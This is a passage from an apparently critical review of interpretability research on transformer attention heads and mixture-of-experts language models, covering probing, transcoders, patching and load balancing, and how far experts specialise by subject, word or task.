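| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
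| Factual recall | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads, and that large models that use it may be easier to study than researchers assume.

However, an ablation removes different amounts in the two families. It disables one head in Pythia, but in Qwen2.5 it disables a key-value head and all six or seven query heads that share it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that is half the attention in a layer, compared with a sixteenth in Pythia-1.4B.

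The results change considerably if we count query heads rather than ablations. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B disable up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 needed to break induction in Pythia-1.4B. On IOI, one Qwen2.5 ablation disables six or seven query heads, while Pythia needs only two to five. The gap remains on factual recall, at six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 against 50 or more in Pythia.

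Another possible explanation for that gap is that the ablation damages the general processing of the input, which nearly every task needs, instead of a circuit for recalling facts. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head is in layer 0, the first layer, and the same key-value head is the most important one for both IOI and factual recall, which suggests this kind of general damage. Such damage could also explain why Venkatesh found the same critical head for easy and hard facts.

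The controls do not rule this out. Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of the network for IOI, and heads in other layers for factual recall. Ablating the other key-value heads in layer 0 would be a better control. Xu showed why the control heads should come from the same layer. When OLMo had to continue sequences such as the days of the week, ablating five selected heads in layer 0 cut accuracy by 81 points, but ablating five random heads from that layer cut it by 58 points on average.

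The smallest Qwen2.5 model could be a cleaner example of concentration because its bottleneck isn't in layer 0. But for factual recall, the paper reports one ablation for this model in its table and eight in its text.

Even with better ablations, the comparison could not isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts for factual recall differed too, with plain sentences for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5. Testing three sizes per family does not solve this, because the families differ in these other ways at every size.

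The results show that Qwen2.5 models are very sensitive to the loss of certain key-value heads, but they do not establish that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits. Ablating Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven would be a quick first check. A stronger test, which Venkatesh proposes, is to train matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Researchers could also find a circuit in a multi-head model, convert the model to grouped-query attention, and look for the circuit again. The first grouped-query models were made by this kind of conversion. The control would be a multi-head copy with the same amount of extra training.

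## Are mixture-of-experts layers easier to interpret than dense ones?

MoE layers could be easier to interpret than dense ones because routing reduces the need to pack several features into one neuron. Toy models and probes of real models support this idea, but the main probing method favours MoE models for reasons unrelated to how they store features. Two standard tools, transcoders and quick estimates of patching effects, work worse on MoE layers.

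### Why routing might reduce superposition

A dense layer runs every neuron on every token. A neuron reserved for a rare feature, such as mentions of patent law, would be useless on almost all text, so it is more efficient for several rare features to share it. An MoE layer gains less from sharing because it runs an expert's neurons only on tokens routed to that expert. Features also can't interfere with each other if they belong to experts that never run on the same token.

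*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this idea on toy models. Each model was trained to compress 100 numbers, each representing one feature, into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense model used a single block of 20 dimensions, while the MoE models split the 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts and ran 1, 2 or 5 of them. The dense model stored the most features per dimension. As the number of experts rose, the number of features per dimension fell towards one, which is what fits without superposition.

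Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the effect to routing sparsity, but these three MoE models all ran between a fifth and a quarter of their experts and differed in how many experts they had. The other comparisons kept one expert active while adding more experts, so sparsity and the number of experts changed together.

The mixture-of-experts models had less superposition, but they also recovered the numbers less accurately than the dense model at every level of feature sparsity. This gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

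Neurons can be hard to interpret even when superposition is low. Two features can have perpendicular directions that both involve the same neurons, so each of those neurons responds to both features. Chaudhari and colleagues measured superposition, which left open how readable the neurons in real models are.

### Can one neuron detect a concept?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared neurons in six dense and six MoE language models. Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how many neurons a probe needs to detect a concept. For a concept such as "this token is in a LaTeX superscript", it works as follows:

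1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and record every neuron's activation on each.
2. For each neuron j, calculate the gap between its average activation on examples and on other tokens: aⱼ = |mean(hⱼ | example) − mean(hⱼ | other)|.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest gaps.
4. Train a probe on those k neurons with three quarters of the tokens, and test it on the rest.
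5. Repeat for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64.

The probe's score is F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of the concept's examples that it finds). A perfect probe scores 1. If a probe that reads one neuron scores about as well as one that reads 64, that neuron carries most of the information the probe needs. If the score climbs with k, the number of neurons the probe reads, the model spreads the concept over many neurons.

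The 58 concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX, code and simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the MoE models, then reported the best result. They tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it.

In MoE models, a single neuron (k = 1) often scored close to the best result for any number of neurons k. Dense models trailed MoE models most at k = 1. The MoE advantage was larger with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of its 8 experts (a routing sparsity of 0.25), beat its dense counterparts but scored noticeably below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 (about 0.06). OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which is similar in total size but uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that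 sparse routing, more than size, explains the cleaner neurons.

### Does the test favour MoE models?

Reporting only the best expert gives MoE models more chances to score well by luck. The table shows how many layers or experts the best score for each concept is chosen from, based on the models' dimensions. The last column assumes that routers spread tokens evenly.

| Model | Routing sparsity | Layers or experts probed | Neurons in total | Test tokens for each |
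|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 0.35 million | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1/4 | 256 | 3.67 million | about 310 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1/8 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | about 160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1/16 | 6,144 | 4.72 million | about 80 |

In these models, sparser routing goes with more candidates and noisier scores. If a probe's true accuracy is 85%, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 1 percentage point on 1,250 tokens and 4 points on 80. The highest of several thousand noisy scores will usually overstate that candidate's true accuracy. Testing on held-out tokens doesn't prevent this if researchers also use them to pick the best candidate, and Herbst and colleagues don't describe a separate set for that choice.

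Filtering tokens by route also changes the task. If a router sends mostly code to an expert, the expert's neurons only have to tell one piece of code from another, while a dense neuron has to cope with all kinds of text. Some of this help is legitimate, because researchers can see which experts ran and use that to interpret a neuron. But the filter can also upset the balance between examples and other tokens. If a share p of the tokens are examples, a probe that always answers yes has an F1 of

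2p / (1 + p)

A probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.67 when half the tokens are positive and 0.95 when nine in ten are. Herbst and colleagues describe balancing the tokens before the filter, but not after it. Unless they also rebalanced afterward, an expert that receives mostly nouns could score 0.95 on "noun" with a single neuron (k = 1) that carries no information.

The comparison of OLMoE with OLMo-7B shows that total size alone doesn't explain the advantage. The other problems remain, because OLMoE has three times as many neurons, 32 times as many candidates for the best score, and the benefit of the filter. A fairer test would choose the best expert on separate tokens and probe the dense model on the same token subsets that the experts received.

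Extra neurons may make a model easier to interpret even without routing. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained small dense transformers on chess games and measured how well the best single neuron detected each of many facts about the board. Widening the feed-forward layers raised the average score. Wider layers might need less superposition, or they might just provide more neurons to choose from.

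A successful probe also doesn't show that a neuron responds only to the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases. In dense models, the best neurons separated the phrases from other text almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance. But the text that activated these neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase. In the MoE model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the text that most strongly activated the best neurons contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

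This is better evidence that MoE neurons can be more specific, because a neuron fails the test if it responds more strongly to something else. But Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 90,000 routed neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in the dense Gemma 3 4B, so the result still doesn't separate the effect of routing from that of width.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) trained small dense and MoE models on the same text to control for training data. It studied the 768 numbers that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, not the neurons inside the layer. A language model described what each number responds to, then tested the description on new passages. After a correction for descriptions vague enough to fit other numbers, the descriptions scored 0.375 for the dense model and only 0.268 for the MoE model.

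This is probably because all the active experts write to the same 768 numbers. When Mankash and colleagues gave each expert its own number to write to, the score rose to 0.523. So the layer's output isn't necessarily cleaner, even if the neurons inside its experts are.

Routing can't reduce superposition in a shared expert, because that expert processes every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced 23 short prompts through Gemma 4 26B-A4B and found that, in most layers, the routed experts together accounted for at most about half of the influence on the output. So cleaner neurons in the routed experts would make only part of such a layer easier to understand.

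### Can a sentence describe a whole expert?

Herbst and colleagues also treated each expert as a single unit. To find text on which an expert had a large effect, they multiplied the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector, gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. They gave a language model 20 snippets for which this product was high, along with the tokens that the expert promoted, and had it write a one-sentence label. A scorer model then used the label to classify 20 other snippets, half of them from text on which the expert was highly active.

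Researchers labelled every expert in 14 layers across three models. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert's label, about closing braces in LaTeX maths, scored 1.0. Another expert promotes verbs in general, but its label mentioned only verbs of achievement and overcoming. That label scored 0.18 because the scorer rejected ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

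These scores are less impressive than they look. With equal numbers of positive and negative snippets, always answering "active" scores 0.67. The positive snippets also came from each expert's 40 highest-valued snippets, so a label only had to describe the expert's most extreme activity.

*RouterInterp* repeated the labelling method with a stricter scorer. It tested each expert's label on 15 positive and 85 negative examples, with the positives drawn from anywhere the expert was active. The labels averaged 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, while always answering "active" would score 0.26. A label can evidently fit an expert's strongest activity but miss much of the rest, which also matters for the dispute over whether experts specialise by subject, word or task.

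To check the labels against the model's output, Herbst and colleagues took 30 OLMoE experts and had a language model write 20 prompts for each. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the chosen expert should run at "the" and promote the target word, "room". They ranked all 64 experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each expert's output directly raises the target word's score. In most cases, the chosen expert ranked first or at least in the top eight.

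The top-eight result is weak evidence. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score will rank in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the chosen expert failed to run 80% of the time, but a random expert would fail to run 87.5% of the time if routing were even.

The more useful finding is that experts consistently ran on the prompts written for them. Direct attribution doesn't measure effects that pass through later layers, so ablating the experts would be a stronger test of the labels.

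### Are transcoders useful on MoE layers?

Researchers train transcoders to replace a layer's neurons with a larger set of clearer features. MoE layers have so many neurons that the set may not be much larger. Shabalin and Piotrowski give the example of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 routed experts and one shared expert in each layer, with 512 neurons in each expert:

257 × 512 = 131,584 neurons

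A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two features, so copying every neuron would use essentially all of the transcoder's features.

They trained transcoders on one layer of this model and counted the features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. With the usual random initialisation, 15.8% of features matched. The share rose to 30.7% with neuron initialisation, which starts the features from the neurons' own input directions. The matching features covered only 25.6% of the layer's neurons with random initialisation and 44.0% with neuron initialisation. In a layer of the dense Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about 256,000 features matched 93% of the neurons.

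The transcoder was therefore too small to add much to the neurons, and it failed to copy most of them. Its other features could still be useful, but similar features in dense models varied more between training runs and did little to reproduce the layer's local behaviour.

Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend making transcoders at least four times as wide as the layer they replace, which would mean about 526,000 features for this Qwen3.5 layer. They conclude that researchers should in practice avoid transcoders on MoE models. The experiment covers only one layer, and longer training or another model might give better results.

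Bistras and Johnson (2026) instead give each expert its own small dictionary in *The Router Already Knows*. When the model's router picks an expert, it also selects that expert's dictionary, so the transcoder doesn't have to learn the routing. On one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, this transcoder explained 43.2% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 34.7% for a version with the same number of parameters but no information about which expert had run. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people could understand the resulting features.

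### How does rerouting affect patching?

Running a separate patch for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change, and the estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate up to the full patch. That assumption fails in an MoE model if the patch changes a later router's choice, because switching experts makes the output jump.

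Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured this problem on multiple-choice questions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. In one to three layers, they replaced an expert that had run at the last token with one that had not. They used gradients to predict how this would change the score gap between the reference answer and its main rival, and compared the prediction with the actual change.

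Holding later expert choices fixed reduced the average prediction error from 0.0553 to 0.0002 on Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 on Gemma. The patches kept over 90% of their usual average effect, so smaller effects do not explain the drop. Rerouting caused nearly all of the error. Calculating gradients at 20 points along the patch instead of 5 barely helped, because gradients between jumps contain no information about the size of the jumps.

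Xu and colleagues developed a correction that estimates the effect of later expert switches. It reduced the error by 60% to 63% on Qwen and 22% to 47% on Gemma, but it currently takes more computation than running the patches directly.

Direct patching avoids the estimation error, but rerouting still affects the result. Running each patch twice, once with free routing and once with later expert choices fixed, would help measure this effect. Researchers also need to record which experts ran, because changing a router's scores doesn't always change which experts it selects. When *RouteVerify* (2026) copied router scores from one example to another, the selected experts changed in 63 of 64 cases in a Gemma model but in 49 of 64 in a gpt-oss model.

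## Do experts specialise by subject, by word or by task?

Experts can specialise in all three ways, sometimes within a single layer. In one layer of the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found an expert mainly for Java programming, another for front-end web code and others for punctuation. Earlier papers disagreed mainly because most of them counted how often the router picks each expert, which is a crude guide to what the expert does, and because they studied models whose developers used different rules for spreading tokens across experts.

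### The conflicting accounts

Researchers usually test this by running a model on different kinds of text, such as code, research papers and fiction, and counting how often the router picks each expert for each kind. If experts specialise by subject, code and fiction should use different experts. If they specialise by word, a comma should go to the same experts in both.

The experts in Mixtral and OpenMoE, two early open MoE models, seemed to specialise by word. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results for both models as hardly any specialisation by subject and some by token. OpenMoE's developers called the specialisation they found "context-independent", meaning that a token goes to much the same experts whatever text surrounds it.

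*OLMoE* reported clearer differences in expert use between subjects than in Mixtral. *DeepSeekMoE*, which describes the design that DeepSeek-V3 uses for its expert layers, also argued for specialised experts, but with another kind of evidence. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), *DeepSeekMoE* measured the impact of excluding the top experts. A sharp drop in performance would show that the remaining experts cannot do the excluded experts' work, but not whether that work is tied to a subject such as chemistry or to particular words or symbols such as commas.

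Olson and colleagues (2025) reported that routing in large MoE models is sensitive to meaning. They compared pairs of sentences that use the same word in the same sense or in different senses, and found that the chosen experts overlapped more when the sense matched. A router that used only the word itself would treat "bank" the same way in "river bank" and "savings bank". Herbst and colleagues instead described experts as specialising in fine-grained tasks.

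### Load balancing limits how far experts can specialise

Part of the disagreement comes from the load-balancing penalty that developers add during training. For a layer with N experts, its standard form is

N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and the sum runs over all experts. The result depends heavily on which tokens the developers include when they calculate f.

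Suppose a layer has two experts and uses one per token. One GPU is processing only code and another only poetry. The router sends all the code to expert A and all the poetry to expert B, with complete confidence. If each GPU calculates the penalty on its own tokens, both get

2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2

If the GPUs pool their counts first, each expert has half the tokens, and the penalty is

2 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 1

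which is the same as for perfectly even routing. So the first method punishes the router for specialising by subject, while the second doesn't mind.

Qiu and colleagues point out that most open training software balanced expert use within each micro-batch, the tokens on one GPU at a given moment. These tokens typically come from a handful of sequences, often all from one domain. The researchers trained MoE models of 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters with this method and with balancing over the whole batch (global-batch balancing). With micro-batch balancing, code, maths and literature used the experts at similar rates, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15. With global-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on maths. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code.

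Qiu and colleagues also switched one model from micro-batch to global-batch balancing partway through training. When they switched after a tenth of the training steps, prediction improved only about half as much as it did with global balancing from the start. The router's way of assigning tokens to experts had apparently become hard to change early in training. If so, two models with the same architecture and final balancing rule could still have experts that specialise differently.

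These are good controlled experiments on how balancing affects expert selection, since the models share their architecture and data. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measured how often experts were selected, so the experiments don't establish what the frequently selected experts contribute.

#### Qwen3

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team adopted global-batch balancing for Qwen3's MoE models "to encourage expert specialization" and removed the shared experts used in its previous MoE generation. Qiu and colleagues, several of whom belong to the Qwen Team, used experimental models with four shared experts each. Their results explain why the team chose global-batch balancing, but they don't show how specialised Qwen3's own experts are. Zhuo and colleagues provide better evidence on that because they studied a Qwen3 model directly.

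#### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek balances its experts mainly without a penalty. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. The router gives each expert i a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 for the current token.
2. It adds a bias bᵢ to each score and picks the eight experts with the highest totals sᵢ + bᵢ.
3. It weights the chosen experts' outputs using the original scores, without the bias.
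4. After each training step, it lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded one.

If two experts score 0.60 and 0.59 for the last available place, a bias of −0.02 on the first gives the place to the second. The second expert's score still reflects the token's content, but that expert ran because the first had been receiving too many tokens.

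This method balances the total load well. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the busiest expert in a layer of a 1-billion-parameter model received on average 72% more tokens than an even share with the usual penalty and 4% more with the bias method. These counts cover a whole validation set, so an expert can still receive many tokens on one subject and almost none on another.

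DeepSeek-V3 keeps a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, to discourage extreme imbalance within any single sequence. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the claim that the model has no penalty.

DeepSeek's evidence on specialisation comes from two other models of about 16 billion parameters each, one using the penalty and the other the bias method. DeepSeek ran both on three domains of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and calculated each expert's relative load, which is the number of tokens it received divided by the number it would receive under an even split. The loads varied more between experts and domains in the model with the bias method, across all layers.

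This comparison supports a claim about load balancing, but it doesn't show what the experts in the much larger DeepSeek-V3 do, or even how unevenly that model uses them on different subjects. Like other selection counts, relative load doesn't measure what an expert does with the tokens it receives.

DeepSeek attributes the difference to the range of text over which the load has to be even, rather than to the bias itself. The penalty in its 16-billion-parameter baseline applied within each sequence. When DeepSeek trained 1-billion-parameter models with a penalty over the whole batch instead, the validation loss was 2.253, the same as with the bias method and slightly better than the 2.258 with the sequence-level penalty. Qiu and colleagues found that models trained with the bias method predicted text much worse when it was applied to small batches than to large ones. Both comparisons measure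 prediction quality, so they support this explanation of specialisation only indirectly.

Hardware affects DeepSeek-V3's routing too. The developers spread each layer's 256 experts over eight groups of GPUs, 32 to a group, and let each token go to at most four groups, so only 128 experts are available to each token. An expert with one of the eight highest scores for a token may not be selected if the other experts in its group score poorly.

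#### Does balancing explain the older results?

*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) attributes OpenMoE's lack of subject experts to micro-batch balancing, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that such balancing also partly explains the lack in Mixtral. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect instead that Mixtral's developers created its experts from a dense model's feed-forward layers, which would have made the experts start out alike. Nobody has tested either explanation by retraining Mixtral, but the experiments of Qiu and colleagues show that the balancing explanation could work.

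### Routing as a by-product of geometry

Wang and colleagues argue that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its hidden states (the vectors that enter the router), and that the router merely passes it on. If P is the router's matrix, then for any two hidden states h₁ and h₂,

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If two hidden states are close together, their router scores must be close too. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version of this bound that takes account of the directions in which real hidden states vary, and they confirmed the pattern in five models.

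The bound holds in only one direction. Two very different hidden states can still get the same scores, because the scores may not depend on how the states differ. DeepSeek-V3's hidden states have 7,168 dimensions, but its router calculates only 256 scores from them, so a hidden state could change along at least 6,912 dimensions without affecting the scores. It is therefore risky to infer that a model represents two texts similarly from the fact that it routes them to the same experts.

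Despite the paper's title, its main result is compatible with experts that specialise by subject, and explains how they could come to do so. A model's hidden states contain information about the subject, and a linear router can respond to it. Wang and colleagues found that maths texts and general web texts had less similar hidden states, and used less similar sets of experts, than texts from the same source.

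Wang and colleagues' experiments also count against purely word-based routing. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the token "apple" used similar experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers as the hidden state took in more of the context. In OpenMoE, by contrast, routing didn't depend on context. Wang and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, but they didn't test that explanation.

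#### Why the patterns are hard to read

Wang and colleagues are more sceptical that people can make sense of expert use. They took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition maths questions and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the router's picks. The lists overlapped by about 60% when two models had solved the same question. The overlap was about the same when one model had solved different questions, and much higher when one model had attempted the same question repeatedly.

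So the way a solution is written appears to affect routing about as much as the question does. But all the texts in this experiment were solutions to maths problems, so a maths expert would have been active throughout, and the result isn't evidence against maths experts.

Studying only prompts can mislead researchers about how experts specialise. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model was reading them. Expert use diverged once the model started answering the question. Wang and colleagues then removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, keeping the 12 used most on a single unrelated paragraph. This hardly affected the model's predictions on prompts but made its predictions on answers substantially worse.

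The suspected cause of the effect is the fixed format in which gpt-oss begins its reasoning. An ERNIE model that doesn't produce such reasoning showed no comparable effect. The problem may therefore be limited to certain models, but researchers would also need to examine the text that a model generates to know which ones.

If all hidden states share a common component, that component pushes every token towards the same experts. Wang and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, the usual load-balancing penalty trains the router to ignore it. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b but not in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced load with the bias method. The comparison is weak because Trinity-Mini's developers also used a different optimiser, and the model's hidden states didn't grow more alike with depth, so its router had less of a shared component to ignore.

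### Splitting each feature between the experts

Zhuo and colleagues trained an SAE on the combined output of an MoE layer and asked how much each expert contributes to each feature the SAE finds, so they didn't have to choose subjects in advance.

This is possible because the operations involved are simple sums. The layer's output y is the sum of the active experts' outputs uⱼ, each multiplied by its router weight gⱼ. To calculate how active a feature is, the SAE takes the dot product of y with that feature's vector w and adds a constant b. The dot product of a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so

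w · y + b = Σ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + b

The SAE then sets all but its most active features to zero and leaves the values of those active features unchanged. Each active feature's value therefore splits exactly into one part per expert plus the constant.

Take a layer whose output has just two dimensions, and a feature with w = (1, 2) and b = −0.2. Three experts are active:

| Expert | Router weight | Expert's output | w · output | Contribution |
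|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | (1, −1) | −1 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.9, and adding the constant brings the feature's activation to 0.7. Adding up the weighted outputs first gives y = (0.7, 0.1) and the same activation. Expert A has the largest router weight, but expert B makes the largest contribution to this feature. A selection count would weight all three experts equally.

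Zhuo and colleagues drop negative contributions and calculate each expert's share of the rest. Here, B's share is 0.9 / 1.1, or 82%. The split is exact before this step, but the shares don't fully account for the activation because they omit the negative contributions. In the real model, the step removed an average of 1.3 of the eight active experts in layer 30. The method also inherits any errors the SAE makes in reconstructing the layer's output.

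#### How concentrated are the contributions?

The researchers trained SAEs with about a million features each on layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, and collected statistics on 1.5 billion tokens. In layer 30, the highest of the eight router weights averaged 0.231 and the lowest 0.074. The experts' contributions to a feature were more uneven, with the largest share averaging 0.512 and the smallest 0.005.

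Some of this concentration would appear even if experts did not specialise in particular features. If eight equally weighted experts made random contributions to a feature, following an exponential distribution, the largest would average 34% of the total, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. The gap between 0.231 and 0.512 therefore does not directly measure specialisation.

A better test is whether the same expert keeps contributing to the same feature. Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's shares over the whole corpus and counted an expert as dominant for a feature if its average share was at least 20%. Exactly one expert was dominant for 57.4% of the features in layer 4, 62.1% in layer 30 and 56.7% in layer 46. Between 4% and 14% of features had no dominant expert. The 20% threshold is fairly low, so a single dominant expert doesn't necessarily supply most of a feature's activation.

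#### Java, web pages and fitness

To find out what the experts do, the researchers had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 of the features that each expert dominates in layer 30. They had it judge how many of the descriptions fit a given theme, and compared the result with that for a random sample of features from the other 127 experts.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features | Share among other experts' features |
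|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Expert 50 dominates features for Java import statements and Android libraries, while expert 57 dominates features for page layout and browser events. Counting all code as one subject would hide this division. However, these four experts are clear examples, and Zhuo and colleagues chose each theme after reading descriptions of the expert's features. The high percentages are therefore not typical of all 128 experts.

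Expert 72 is less coherent. Its features concern both algorithms and physical exercise, which have no obvious connection. Experts like this may help explain why the single-sentence labels in *RouterInterp* fitted so poorly.

Expert 72 also shows how specialising in a subject can look like specialising in a word. It dominates a feature that is active only on the "<=" in the loop condition of a binary search. Someone listing the tokens that reach this expert would see "<=" and might conclude that it handles punctuation, although the feature depends on the surrounding algorithm.

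Zhuo and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label all 128 experts in layer 30 and sort the labels into groups it chose itself. It put 28 experts under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 went into three groups that aren't subjects: text form, language, and entities and identifiers. Text form, which includes punctuation and document structure, had 21 of these. So both sides of the older dispute could find supporting examples in this layer.

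The evidence comes from one model, and language models did the labelling. Zhuo and colleagues didn't ablate expert 50 to see whether the model gets worse at Java. They suggest that removing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates, but leave this for others to test.

### Subject neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at single neurons within the experts of six models. They scored each neuron's importance for a domain by

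importance = √( Σ (p × a)² ) × ‖w‖

where p is the router's weight for the neuron's expert on a given token, a is the neuron's activation, w is the vector through which the neuron adds to the output, and the sum runs over all tokens in the domain's texts. A neuron gets a high score only if it is active, has a substantial effect on the output and belongs to an expert that the router uses.

The texts covered chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code. All except code came in two formats, free-form text and multiple-choice questions, which made nine groups. The researchers split each group's documents into two halves and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. Two halves of the same group shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Different groups shared 15% to 24%, while random selection would give about 6%.

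The two halves of a group shared particular neurons inside each expert, as well as the experts themselves. If each half had drawn as many neurons from each expert as it did, but at random, their overlap would have been 22 to 40 percentage points lower.

#### The format of the task matters too

Zhou and colleagues also compared free-form and multiple-choice texts on the same broad subject. Averaged over the models and several selection sizes, the two formats shared only 35% of their top neurons, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. So the task affects which neurons matter, even when the broad subject is the same. The formats also differ somewhat in content, because the multiple-choice maths group includes science questions. This probably makes the effect of format look larger than it is.

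A pruning experiment provides causal evidence that Qwen3-30B-A3B needs particular neurons to write code. The researchers removed half the model's routed neurons, keeping those with the highest total importance across eleven groups of text. The model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell to 0.61 out of 100. When they calculated importance only on the five free-form groups and removed the same number of neurons, the model scored 63.41. Calculating importance on a mixture of multiple-choice questions and other texts therefore fails to identify the neurons the model needs for code.

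#### How neurons relate to routing

Most experts contain important neurons for several domains, but not in equal proportions. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons selected as important for only one group of text, which I call exclusive neurons, and looked for experts that had more than their share of a group's exclusive neurons. On average, these experts made up 13% to 23% of a layer's experts and held 66% to 83% of the group's exclusive neurons. Exclusive neurons were a minority, because 60% to 72% of the neurons selected for one group were also important for another.

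The researchers then checked whether the router prefers these experts on new text from the same group. The table's correlation measures how closely an expert's surplus of a group's neurons matches the router's extra preference for that expert on the group's text. The last column shows how much larger the high-surplus experts' share of the router's picks was on their own group's text than on other groups' text.

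| Model | Experts used per layer | Median correlation | Extra share of picks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.67 | 26.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 64 | 0.65 | 19.6 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.64 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8 of 256 | 0.57 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8 of 256 | 0.57 | 19.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Some of this relationship comes from how the score is calculated. A neuron accumulates importance only on tokens that reach its expert, so an expert that the router often selects for code will tend to have neurons that score highly for code. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often the router uses each expert, the median correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38, depending on the model. These corrected figures are better evidence of how routing relates to what the neurons do, and they suggest a modest link.

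Neurons and experts also develop differently during training. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's pre-training, the ranking of experts by importance stayed almost the same (median correlation 0.99), while the ranking of neurons changed more (0.94). The neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34. Later training to turn the model into an assistant barely changed either ranking. Researchers who study a base model can therefore expect many of the same neurons to matter in the assistant made from it, although another model, Instella, changed more during the first stage of fine-tuning.

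### How far do the accounts agree?

Much of the dispute disappears once it is clear what each group of researchers measured.

| What researchers measured | Main result | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How often the router picks each expert on different subjects (Qiu and colleagues) | Subject specialisation is clear with global-batch balancing and nearly absent with micro-batch balancing | How much each chosen expert contributes |
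| Which experts process the same word in different contexts (Wang and colleagues) | Similar experts in the first layer, more varied ones later | What the experts do with the word |
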